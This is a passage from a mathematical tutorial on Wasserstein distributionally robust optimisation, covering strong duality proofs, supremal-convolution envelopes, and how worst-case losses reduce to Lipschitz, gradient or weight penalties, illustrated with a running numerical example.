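The first line subtracts the average cost and adds it back. The second bounds the average cost by the budget, which requires $\gamma \ge 0$. The third replaces the plan's destination for each $x$ with the one that maximises the expression inside the expectation. The expectation then depends only on $x$, which has distribution $\hat P$ under every such plan, so it is an average over the training data.

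The final expression doesn't depend on $P$, so it bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball. This holds for any γ, so a modeller who can compute $l_\gamma$ has a valid upper bound without minimising over γ.

### The hard direction

It remains to show that the bound is tight for the best γ. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) does this by treating the worst expected loss as a function $V(\rho)$ of the budget.

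This function is increasing, because a larger budget allows more distributions. It is also concave. If $P_1$ needs a budget of $\rho_1$ and $P_2$ needs $\rho_2$, an equal mixture of the two needs at most $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie on or above its graph. The lowest such line with slope γ has height $\gamma\rho+\sup_{\rho'}[V(\rho')-\gamma\rho']$ at $\rho$, and so

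$$V(\rho)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\sup_{\rho'\ge0}\big[V(\rho')-\gamma\rho'\big]\Big\}.$$

The supremum over $\rho'$ is the best result for an adversary who faces no limit on total transport cost but a penalty of γ per unit. This adversary can treat each data point separately, sending the mass at $\xi_i$ wherever $l(u)-\gamma c(u,\xi_i)$ is largest. The supremum is therefore the average of $l_\gamma(\xi_i)$, which completes the proof. If $V(\rho)$ is infinite, the right side is also infinite by weak duality.

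The duality formula does not require the loss to be convex, concave or even continuous. With finitely many data points, choosing the best destination for each one is straightforward. If $\hat P$ is a general distribution, the choices must form a measurable rule, a condition that Zhang and colleagues call the interchangeability principle. They prove that the duality formula holds for all positive budgets exactly when this principle holds for every positive γ.

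The dual formula can fail if the budget $\rho$ is not positive. Suppose all the data sit at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With any positive budget, the adversary can move all the mass slightly and raise the expected loss to 1. At $\rho=0$ the expected loss is 0, but the dual formula still gives 1.

Earlier proofs needed more mathematical tools. When Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) wrote *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the standard method for these problems was global optimisation, which is slow and scales badly. Their proof used duality theory for optimisation over measures. Blanchet and Murthy wanted to cover random processes, such as an insurer's reserves over time, so they used approximation to extend the result from compact sets to much larger spaces. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a very similar theorem days later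 in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

| Proof | Centre of the ball | Transport cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Empirical distribution on a convex subset of $\mathbb R^d$ | A norm (order 1) | Maximum of finitely many concave functions |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Any distribution on a complete, separable metric space | Lower semicontinuous, zero only for mass that stays put | Upper semicontinuous |
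| Gao and Kleywegt | Any distribution on a complete, separable metric space | Any power $d^p$ with $p\ge1$ | Upper semicontinuous |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any distribution, given interchangeability | Any measurable cost with $c(x,x)=0$ | Any measurable loss |

Gao and Kleywegt's proof is longer than the one above, but it constructs the worst case. The slope of the dual objective at γ is $\rho$ minus the average cost of the moves that attain the suprema. This average cost is at most $\rho$ just above the best γ and at least $\rho$ just below it. A suitable mixture of the two sets of moves therefore has average cost exactly $\rho$, and its expected loss is arbitrarily close to the dual value.

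### The price of transport

The multiplier γ is the penalty per unit of transport. The adversary's preferred moves would exceed the transport budget if γ were too low and leave part of it unused if γ were too high.

Once γ is known, the worst-case perturbation of each data point can be found separately. The maximiser of $l(u)-\gamma c(u,\xi_i)$ is an adversarial example for $\xi_i$, with a penalty on distance instead of the fixed limit $\varepsilon$.

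Blanchet and Murthy show that a transport plan and a multiplier γ are both optimal if the plan sends mass from each point $x$ only to maximisers $u$ of $l(u)-\gamma c(u,x)$, and uses the whole budget unless γ is zero. If γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to points where the loss is highest, and DRO becomes worst-case robust optimisation.

If the cost is 0 up to a distance of $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, the formula again gives the ordinary adversarial training loss, because for any positive $\gamma$ the inner supremum is the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the data point, and the term $\gamma\rho$ can be made arbitrarily small by taking $\gamma$ close to 0. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem does not cover this cost, which is zero between some distinct points, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues does.

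### The running example at order 2

In the running example the squared-distance cost is $(u-x)^2$ and the budget is $\rho=0.5^2=0.25$. The inner problem is to maximise

$$u^2-\gamma(u-x)^2 .$$

For $\gamma>1$ this is a concave function of $u$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $u=\gamma x/(\gamma-1)$, and if that point lies in the interval from −3 to 3, the surrogate loss is

$$l_\gamma(x)=\frac{\gamma x^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

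At the data point 0 the maximiser is 0 and the surrogate loss is 0. At 2 the maximiser is $2\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which lies in the interval when $\gamma\ge3$. The dual objective is then

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}+\frac12\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{\gamma-1}=\frac{\gamma}{4}+2+\frac{2}{\gamma-1}.$$

Its derivative vanishes when $(\gamma-1)^2=8$, so the optimal $\gamma$ is $1+\sqrt8\approx3.83$. The point 0 does not move, the point 2 moves to $2+1/\sqrt2\approx2.71$, and the worst-case expected loss is about 3.66. The primal problem confirms this, since the average squared distance is $\tfrac12\times0.5=0.25$, exactly the budget, and the expected loss is $\tfrac12(2+1/\sqrt2)^2\approx3.66$.

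Other prices give valid but looser bounds:

| Price γ | Point 2 moves to | Average squared distance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 3.83 | 2.71 | 0.25 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.025 | 4.72 |

The optimal dual multiplier is also the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with $\rho$. Here the multiplier is about 3.83, so increasing $\rho$ from 0.25 to 0.26 should add about $3.83\times0.01\approx0.038$ to the worst-case loss, and it does.

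The pointwise adversary reaches an average loss of only 3.25, although moving both points by 0.5 uses the same average squared distance of 0.25. Half of that average comes from moving 0 to 0.5. With a penalty of 3.83 per unit of squared distance, this move would add a penalty of about 0.96 and raise the loss at that point by only 0.25. Moving 2 to 2.5 adds the same penalty but raises the loss there by 2.25. At 2.5, the loss is still rising at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, while the penalty is rising at 3.83. The two rates become equal at 2.71. Compared with the pointwise adversary, leaving 0 in place lowers the average loss by 0.125 and moving 2 further raises it by 0.54, which accounts for the difference of about 0.41.

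### When a data point has to split

In the running example, each data point has a single best destination. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case distribution is then unique. If two destinations tie for a point, the adversary may need to split that point's mass between them.

In the earlier example of four correctly classified images, the order-2 adversary caused three errors using 0.86 of its allowed total squared distance of 1. The fourth image is at a distance of 2 from the nearest misclassified input, so moving it there needs a squared distance of 4, but only 0.14 remains. A distribution can still use that remainder by moving 3.5% of the fourth image's mass across the decision boundary. This raises the worst-case error rate from 75% to $3.035/4$, or about 75.9%. The dual multiplier on squared distance is 1/4. At this value, moving the fourth image adds one error and a penalty of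 one, so the dual objective is the same whether the image moves or stays.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with mass on at most $N+1$ points, where $N$ is the number of data points. In this distribution, $N-1$ data points each move to a single place, and the remaining one splits between at most two. The dual multiplier on the budget constraint determines the possible destinations of each data point, which leaves only the fraction of its mass that goes to each. Choosing these fractions is a linear program in which the budget is the only constraint the data points share, so some solution splits at most one of them.

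If the loss is concave in the input, the transport cost is convex in the destination and the domain is convex, no data point's mass needs to be split. Moving all of it to the average of two destinations costs no more than splitting it between them, and the loss there is at least as high as the average of the two losses. For other losses, Gao and Kleywegt show that replacing each of the $N$ data points by $K$ copies, which can move separately, reduces the error from moving points whole to at most a constant divided by $NK$, provided that the loss grows at most linearly with distance and the optimal dual multiplier is above the minimum described next.

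On an unbounded domain, a worst-case distribution may not exist. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with all the data at 0 on the real line, loss $u^2$ and an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Moving a mass of $\varepsilon/r$ to the point $r$ uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon r$, which grows without bound as $r$ increases. Whether the worst-case expected loss is finite depends on how fast the loss grows relative to $d^p$. Gao and Kleywegt define a growth rate as the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to $d^p$ far from the data, and show that the dual bound is infinite for any multiplier below this rate. For $u^2$ the rate is infinite at order 1 and equal to 1 at order 2, so the worst-case expected loss over an order-2 ball is finite even on the whole line.

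The worst-case expected loss can also be finite without being attained. With data at 0, loss $\max(0,u-1)$ and an order-1 ball, moving a mass of $\varepsilon/r$ to $r$ gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon(1-1/r)$. This tends to $\varepsilon$ as $r$ grows, but no distribution in the ball attains it. On a bounded domain, such as the pixel range of an image, mass cannot be moved arbitrarily far.

### When training becomes a convex program

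Without duality, training means minimising over θ a quantity that is itself a maximum over distributions. With the dual in its place, both outer operations are minimisations and merge into one:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\gamma\ge0}\;\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\big[l(\theta,u)-\gamma c(u,\xi_i)\big].$$

If the loss is convex in θ for every fixed $u$, the whole problem is convex. Since γ enters linearly, the expression in brackets is convex in θ and γ together, and a supremum of convex functions is convex. But convexity alone does not make the problem solvable, because we still have to compute the supremum over $u$.

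Least-squares regression has a closed form. Suppose the model predicts $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ for a target $y$, and the adversary can move the input anywhere in $\mathbb R^d$, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost, but cannot change the target. Write $r_i$ for the prediction error on example $i$. The algebra of the running example gives a surrogate loss of $\gamma r_i^2/(\gamma-\|\beta\|^2)$ for $\gamma>\|\beta\|^2$, and minimising over γ leaves

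$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|\Big)^2 .$$

The running example has errors 0 and 2 and a weight of norm 1, which gives $(\sqrt2+0.5)^2\approx3.66$ again. Robust training here penalises large weights, because an input perturbation of a given size changes the prediction in proportion to $\|\beta\|$.

For logistic regression with an order-1 ball and fixed labels, the loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\langle\beta,x\rangle))$ never rises faster than $\|\beta\|$ per unit of distance, but approaches that rate far out on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the penalty per unit of distance is at least $\|\beta\|$, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the surrogate equals the original loss. If the penalty is lower, the adversary can gain without limit by moving a point far enough. The optimal penalty is therefore $\|\beta\|$, and training minimises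 the ordinary average loss plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|$. The adversary approaches this worst case by moving a vanishing fraction of the data an enormous distance, rather than by perturbing every example slightly.

If the adversary may also change a label at a cost of κ, each example's surrogate gains the term $\max(0,\,y\langle\beta,x\rangle-\kappa\gamma)$, which penalises correct classifications made with too much confidence. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats a wider class of generalised linear models with changeable labels, whose losses have the form $\Psi(\langle\beta,x\rangle)-y\langle\beta,x\rangle$, where Ψ must be convex, smooth and Lipschitz.

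The maximum over the two labels makes the objective non-smooth, and earlier methods used general solvers that become much slower as the data set grows. Yu and colleagues instead rewrite the objective with one auxiliary variable per example, each between −1 and 1. The resulting problem is smooth, convex in the model parameters and the dual multiplier, and concave in the auxiliary variables, so algorithms can solve it by processing a few examples at a time.

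The problem is also solvable when the loss is the maximum of $J$ concave functions of the input, as with the hinge loss of a support vector machine, $\max(0,1-y\langle\beta,x\rangle)$, where $J=2$. For each data point and each concave piece, finding the best move is a concave maximisation, which has its own convex dual. When the domain is convex and closed, Kuhn and colleagues combine these duals into one finite convex program with a constraint for every pair of data point and piece. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) adds a second finite convex program, whose solution is a worst-case distribution.

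For a neural network, the duality theorem still holds at every fixed θ, but the loss is not convex in the weights, so the joint problem over θ and γ is not convex. The inner problem is usually not concave in the input. On a bounded domain, one could approximate any continuous loss by a maximum of concave functions, but a deep network may need a very large number of them. In practice, training uses gradient ascent to find each adversarial example, and the ascent can stop at a local maximum whose value is below $l_\gamma(\xi_i)$. The total may then no longer be an upper bound on the worst case. Sinha and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by fixing γ in advance, high enough for the transport penalty to outweigh the curvature of the loss.

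## Supremal convolution: replacing the loss with a function that lies above it

The dual formula replaces the loss at each data point with a robust surrogate loss, which is the maximum over all points of the loss there minus a penalty for the distance from the data point. Convex analysts have studied this construction for decades, mostly with the signs reversed. Their results identify the surrogate for each ball and let us write some worst-case losses as the average loss plus a familiar regularisation term.

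### Two envelopes

The supremal convolution of a loss $l$ with a penalty $c$ is the function

$$x\;\mapsto\;\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\big[l(u)-c(u-x)\big].$$

An ordinary convolution integrates a product of two functions over $u$. Here a supremum takes the place of the integral and a difference takes the place of the product. Textbooks treat the infimal convolution, $\inf_u[f(u)+c(u-x)]$, and a change of sign connects the two:

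$$\sup_{u}\big[l(u)-c(u-x)\big]=-\inf_{u}\big[-l(u)+c(u-x)\big].$$

The change of sign turns a theorem about functions that lie below $f$ into one about functions that lie above $l$. However, many textbook results assume that $f$ is convex, so they apply only to concave losses.

For a fixed $u$, the graph of $l(u)-c(u-x)$ over $x$ is a peak centred at $u$ with height $l(u)$. The supremal convolution is the upper outline of all these peaks. If the penalty is a multiple of a norm, $\gamma\|u-x\|$, the peaks are cones whose sides have slope $\gamma$, and the outline is the Pasch-Hausdorff envelope $l_{\gamma,1}$. If the penalty is $\gamma\|u-x\|^2$, the peaks are upside-down bowls, and the outline is the Moreau envelope $l_{\gamma,2}$, also known as the Moreau-Yosida regularisation. By the duality formula, $l_{\gamma,1}$ is the surrogate for an order-1 Wasserstein ball and $l_{\gamma,2}$ is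 the surrogate for an order-2 ball.

Taking the Pasch-Hausdorff envelope a second time changes nothing, while taking the Moreau envelope twice with multiplier $\gamma$ is the same as taking it once with $\gamma/2$. This is because splitting a move into two equal steps leaves the total penalty unchanged if the penalty is proportional to distance, but halves it if the penalty is proportional to squared distance. For the loss $u^2$ on the whole line, the first Moreau envelope is $\gamma x^2/(\gamma-1)$ and the second is $\gamma x^2/(\gamma-2)$, provided that $\gamma>2$. The Moreau envelope lies strictly above the loss wherever the loss has a nonzero gradient, however large $\gamma$ is, whereas the Pasch-Hausdorff envelope can coincide with the loss.

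The word "regularisation" can mislead here, because this envelope does not always smooth the loss. The textbook Moreau envelope of a convex function is smooth even if the function has kinks. Changing the sign gives the same result for concave losses, so the peak of $-|u|$ becomes round. But the envelope of the convex loss $|u|$ is $|x|+1/(4\gamma)$, which keeps the kink, and the envelope of $u^2$ is steeper than $u^2$.

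### The smallest majorant with a given Lipschitz constant

The Pasch-Hausdorff envelope is the smallest function that is never below the loss and has Lipschitz constant at most γ. Zhu and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their paper on kernel smoothing, assuming the envelope is finite.

- It is a majorant, because the supremum includes $u=x$, where the penalty is zero.
- It has Lipschitz constant at most γ. For any points $x$ and $z$, the triangle inequality gives $\|u-x\|\le\|u-z\|+\|z-x\|$, so $l_{\gamma,1}(x)\ge l_{\gamma,1}(z)-\gamma\|z-x\|$. The same holds with $x$ and $z$ exchanged.
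- It is the smallest such function. Let $g$ be any majorant of $l$ with Lipschitz constant at most γ. Then $g(x)\ge g(u)-\gamma\|u-x\|\ge l(u)-\gamma\|u-x\|$ for every $u$, and taking the supremum over $u$ gives $g(x)\ge l_{\gamma,1}(x)$.

If the loss is already γ-Lipschitz, it is its own smallest γ-Lipschitz majorant, so the envelope equals the loss. The envelope is infinite everywhere if the loss has no γ-Lipschitz majorant, as is the case for $u^2$ on the whole line.

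In the running example the domain is the interval from −3 to 3, so the envelope is finite. For a fixed $x$, the expression $u^2-\gamma|u-x|$ is convex in $u$ on either side of $x$, and its maximum must lie at $x$ itself or at an end of the interval. This gives

$$l_{\gamma,1}(x)=\max\big\{x^2,\;9-\gamma(3-|x|)\big\}.$$

The order-1 dual objective adds $0.5\gamma$ to the average of the envelope over the two data points:

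| Price γ | Envelope at 0 | Envelope at 2 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The minimum is 4.5, the same as the worst case found earlier by moving all the mass from 2 to 3. Every multiplier from 3 to 5 attains it. Moving mass to the end of the interval gains 3 per unit of distance from 0 and 5 per unit from 2, so a multiplier between these values leads the adversary to move only the mass at 2.

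### A search over majorants

The order-1 result is an instance of a more general program. Consider a ball defined by any integral probability metric $D_{\mathcal F}$, and suppose that the class $\mathcal F$ of test functions is convex and contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. Write $\|f\|_{\mathcal F}$ for the smallest factor by which one must enlarge $\mathcal F$ before it contains $f$. For the order-1 Wasserstein distance this number is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. For MMD it is the RKHS norm, a case that a later section covers. The program is

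$$\min_{f\ge l}\;\Big\{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal F}\Big\},$$

where $f\ge l$ must hold on the whole domain and not just at the data points.

Every function that satisfies the constraint gives an upper bound on the worst case. For any $P$ in the ball of radius ε around $\hat P$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_P[l] &\le \mathbb E_P[f]\\
&=\mathbb E_{\hat P}[f]+\big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[f]\big)\\
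&\le \mathbb E_{\hat P}[f]+\|f\|_{\mathcal F}\,D_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)\\
&\le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal F}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step uses $f\ge l$. The third holds because $f/\|f\|_{\mathcal F}$ is one of the test functions, so its expectations under $P$ and $\hat P$ differ by at most $D_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)$. The argument requires neither a duality theorem nor convexity of the loss.

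The program trades off the majorant's average on the data against its norm. A majorant that follows the loss closely has a low average but may have a large norm, while a flatter one has a smaller norm but must lie well above the loss in places. The extreme case is the constant function equal to the largest loss, which at order 1 has norm zero and gives the bound of worst-case robust optimisation.

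For an order-1 ball, fix the Lipschitz constant γ that the majorant may have. The Pasch-Hausdorff envelope is the lowest majorant with that constant at every point, so it also has the lowest average on the data. Inserting it leaves only γ to choose:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\;\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\big[l(u)-\gamma\|u-\xi_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the dual formula from the previous section with the distance as the cost. Strong duality holds there, so the program gives the exact worst case.

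Zhu and colleagues assume in this step that the loss has Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. The envelope then equals the loss, and the objective is the average loss plus $\gamma\varepsilon$, which is 5 in the running example. The assumption is unnecessary if one minimises over $\gamma$, and without it the objective in the example is 4.5.

Constants need some care for other metrics. Adding a constant to a function does not change the difference between its expectations under two distributions, but it can change the norm. Husain, in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* (2020), subtracts the best constant first and obtains

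$$\sup_{D_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\inf_{b\in\mathbb R}\|l-b\|_{\mathcal F}.$$

Under total variation, subtracting a constant from the loss can tighten the bound considerably. The test functions are those with absolute value at most 1, so the norm of a function is its largest absolute value, and the metric is twice the total variation distance. A total variation radius of 0.5 therefore means $\varepsilon=1$. In the running example the loss has norm 9, which gives a bound of $2+9=11$, more than the largest loss in the domain. After subtracting 4.5, the loss ranges from −4.5 to 4.5, and the bound falls to $2+4.5=6.5$, which is the exact worst case from the first section.

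Husain also proves an equality for every integral probability metric, on a compact domain. The worst case is the average loss plus a penalty

$$\Lambda(l)=\inf_{f}\Big\{\sup_{u}\big[l(u)-f(u)\big]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[l-f]+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal F}\Big\}.$$

This penalty is itself an infimal convolution, over functions instead of points. It splits the loss into $f$ and $l-f$ and penalises each differently. Adding the average loss cancels $\mathbb E_{\hat P}[l]$ and leaves $\mathbb E_{\hat P}[f]+\sup_u[l(u)-f(u)]+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal F}$. The supremum is the amount by which $f$ must be raised to majorise $l$. Husain's equality therefore amounts to strong duality for the majorant program, in which constants add nothing to the norm penalty. In *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sets of distributions defined through an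 RKHS.

Other test functions lead to other penalties. Husain considers functions whose mean square under some fixed distribution $\mu$ is at most 1. When the best constant is subtracted from the loss, the penalty is ε times the standard deviation of the loss under $\mu$. If the mean squared gradient under $\mu$ is limited to 1 instead, the penalty is ε times the root mean squared gradient of the loss under $\mu$. The distribution $\mu$ should not be the empirical distribution, because limiting the test functions only at the training points leaves them free everywhere else, and the ball then contains no distribution with mass at a new point.

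### When the Lipschitz penalty is exact

The simplest majorant is the loss itself. If it has Lipschitz constant $L$, inserting it into the order-1 program recovers the bound from the first section:

$$\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\xi_i)+\varepsilon L.$$

Minimising the right side is Lipschitz regularisation. The right side is also an upper bound on the ordinary adversarial training loss with the same ε, because the order-1 ball contains the order-infinity ball.

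In the running example $L=6$ and the bound is 5, while the exact worst case is 4.5. The envelope at $\gamma=5$ explains the difference. It follows $u^2$ up to $u=2$ and then the straight line from (2, 4) to (3, 9), with the mirror image on the left. It equals the loss at both data points, so it does not raise the average, yet its Lipschitz constant is 5. The loss has a slope of 6 only at the ends of the interval, where there are no data.

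Kuhn and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constant as the slope of the steepest line segment connecting any two points on a function's graph. An adversary can use only segments that start at a data point. The bound is therefore exact when the adversary can use the whole radius on moves that raise the loss by $L$ per unit of distance. In the running example, this is possible with the loss $u$, and the bound equals the worst case of 1.5. It is impossible at any radius with the loss $u^2$, and even at radius 0.05 the exact value is 2.25 while the bound is 2.3.

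Husain gives a necessary and sufficient condition for equality that looks different. The loss must be an optimal critic, which here means a function that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}[h]-\mathbb E_\mu[h]+\varepsilon\|h\|_{\mathcal F}$$

over all $h$, for some distribution $\mu$. Generative adversarial networks use critics of this kind to tell real data from generated data. But doubling $h$ doubles the whole expression, so its minimum is either zero or minus infinity. It is zero exactly when $\mu$ lies in the ball, and the loss attains it exactly when $\mathbb E_\mu[l]$ exceeds the average training loss by $\varepsilon\|l\|_{\mathcal F}$. The condition thus says that some distribution in the ball attains the bound. It connects DRO with the theory of generative networks, but it does not make equality easier to check.

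*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves equality for convex losses on an entire vector space, and convexity is a condition that one can check. If γ is at least $L$, the envelope equals the loss. If γ is smaller, the loss rises faster than γ somewhere along some line, and because it is convex, it keeps rising at least as fast further along that line. Then $l(u)-\gamma\|u-x\|$ has no upper limit and the envelope is infinite. The optimal γ is therefore $L$, and the worst case is the average loss plus $\varepsilon L$. Logistic regression in the previous section is an example.

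The condition on the domain matters as much as convexity. The loss $u^2$ is convex on the interval from −3 to 3, but the bound still exceeds the worst case by 0.5, because the adversary cannot move mass past the end of the interval. Images are bounded in the same way, since every pixel value lies in a fixed range.

For losses that are not convex, Cranko and colleagues bound the gap between the Lipschitz-regularised loss and the worst case. Let $\breve l$ be the convex envelope of the loss, the largest closed convex function that lies nowhere above it. The worst case for $l$ is at least the worst case for $\breve l$, which their equality for convex functions gives exactly. It is also at least the average loss. Hence

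$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\varepsilon L-\max\Big\{0,\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\breve l)-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[l-\breve l]\Big\}.$$

A loss from Husain's paper illustrates both bounds. Let $l(u)=u+\sin 2u$ on the real line, with normally distributed data of mean zero. The average loss is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 3, so at radius 1 the Lipschitz bound on the worst case is 3. The straight line $u+1$ is also a majorant, and since its average and Lipschitz constant are both 1, it gives a bound of 2. At radius 10, the Lipschitz bound is 30 and the straight line gives 11. The convex envelope is the line $u-1$, which gives a lower bound of $-1+10=9$ at that radius. The true worst case is therefore between 9 and 11, and the Lipschitz bound is about three times as large. This is because it applies the loss's steepest slope to the whole distance, although the loss is that steep only over short stretches.

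If the loss is bounded above, as the error rate is, its convex envelope on a vector space is constant. The bound on the gap is then $\varepsilon L$, the entire penalty, and gives no information about how close the two sides are. Cranko and colleagues show that their bound is tight over a family of data distributions, but their proof places all the data at a maximum of the loss, where no shift can increase the loss. This shows that the gap can be as large as the bound, but not that the gap is small for ordinary data.

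They also compared the two sides in a simulation. They generated 100 random combinations of Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST images and computed the adversarial loss of each with an iterated gradient attack. The Lipschitz-regularised loss was close to the adversarial loss for all 100. This is encouraging, but the kernel width was set to the median distance between images, which made the functions wide and smooth, and a trained network can be far less regular.

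One step in their comparison with adversarial training needs a correction. They consider an adversary who gives each data point its own distance allowance, with a limit on the average allowance, and prove that this adversary attains the order-1 worst case if no single point carries positive mass. They then apply this result to training samples, in which every point carries positive mass. In the running example with radius 0.25, the best such allowances move the point 2 by 0.5 and give an average loss of 3.125. The exact adversary moves half of the mass at 2 to 3 and gets 3.25. For samples in general, the first adversary's loss is only guaranteed not to exceed the worst case.

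### Small balls and gradient penalties

For order 2 the Lipschitz constant no longer determines the penalty. When the radius is small the price is high, the adversary makes short moves, and the gradient at each data point describes the loss well enough. Moving a point $x$ by a distance $t$ in the steepest direction changes the penalised loss by about $t\|\nabla l(x)\|-\gamma t^2$. The best distance is $\|\nabla l(x)\|/(2\gamma)$, and so

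$$l_{\gamma,2}(x)\approx l(x)+\frac{\|\nabla l(x)\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

Let $G$ be the root mean squared gradient over the data, $G^2=\frac1N\sum_i\|\nabla l(\xi_i)\|^2$. The dual objective is then approximately the average loss plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2+G^2/(4\gamma)$, which is smallest at $\gamma=G/(2\varepsilon)$. The result is

$$\sup_{W_2(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\xi_i)+\varepsilon G.$$

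In the running example the gradients are 0 and 4, so $G=\sqrt8$ and the approximation is $2+0.5\sqrt8\approx3.41$. This is below the exact value of 3.66 because the slope of $u^2$ increases as the point moves above 2. A model trained with this penalty therefore has no guarantee, unlike one trained with the Lipschitz penalty.

A limit on the curvature restores the guarantee. Suppose the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $M$ and the domain is convex. Moving a point by $t$ then raises the loss by at most $t\|\nabla l\|+\tfrac12Mt^2$. Averaging over any transport plan with mean squared distance at most $\varepsilon^2$, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the first term, gives

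$$\sup_{W_2(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\xi_i)+\varepsilon G+\tfrac12M\varepsilon^2.$$

This holds at every radius. For $u^2$ the constant is $M=2$, the last term is 0.25, and the bound of 3.66 is exact.

The same calculation works for other orders, with a different average of the gradients:

| Order | Penalty is ε times | Approximation | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
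| Infinity | Mean gradient norm | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 2 | Root mean squared gradient | 3.41 | 3.66 |
| 1 | Largest gradient norm at a data point | 4.00 | 4.50 |

In the last row, unlike the others, the error does not become negligible as the ball shrinks. At radius 0.05, the order-2 penalty is 0.141 and the true increase in loss is 0.144. At order 1, the penalty is 0.2 and the true increase is 0.25. Even with a tiny radius, an order-1 adversary can move a little mass from 2 to 3 and gain 5 per unit of distance, although the gradient at 2 is only 4. For an order $p$ above 1, moving mass $m$ by a distance $D$ uses $mD^p$ of a budget of $\varepsilon^p$, so on a bounded domain long moves can add at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^p$ to the loss, which is negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ as the ball shrinks.

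When perturbations are measured in a norm other than the Euclidean one, the gradient must be measured in the dual norm, $\|g\|_*=\sup_{\|\delta\|\le1}\langle g,\delta\rangle$. This is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of perturbation length. If the perturbation's length is its largest change to any single pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

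Gradient penalties take little compute for a network, and a later section covers attacks that start from the same expansion. But training can make the gradient small at every training point while the loss still rises steeply a short distance away. The curvature constant $M$ would account for this, but it is as hard to find as the Lipschitz constant. A finite $M$ usually doesn't exist for a network with ReLU activations, because their slope changes abruptly.

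### What holds exactly for linear models

The loss of a linear model depends on the input only through the prediction $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, so both kinds of penalty become penalties on the weights. For a general norm, the order-1 penalty for logistic regression from the previous section becomes $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. With fixed labels and inputs ranging over all of $\mathbb R^d$, this penalty is also exact for the hinge loss, which is likewise convex in the input with Lipschitz constant $\|\beta\|_*$.

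Squared loss has no Lipschitz constant on $\mathbb R^d$, and its worst case is infinite for every order below 2 unless the weights are zero. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat all orders from 2 to infinity together. With $r_i$ for the prediction error on example $i$ and fixed targets, they prove that the worst case equals

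$$\sup_{t_1,\dots,t_N\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $t_i$ is the distance by which the adversary moves example $i$. This is the adversary with a shared budget from the section on adversarial training, who moves every data point whole. For squared loss the description is exact, because splitting a point never helps. Spending $s=t^p$ of the budget on an example changes its loss to

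$$r^2+2|r|\|\beta\|_*s^{1/p}+\|\beta\|_*^2s^{2/p},$$

which is a concave function of $s$ when $p\ge2$. Two half-portions of mass moved by different amounts then do no better than the whole portion moved at the same total cost. When $p<2$, the last term grows faster than $s$, so the adversary gains without limit by moving less mass further.

At order 2 the formula becomes

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

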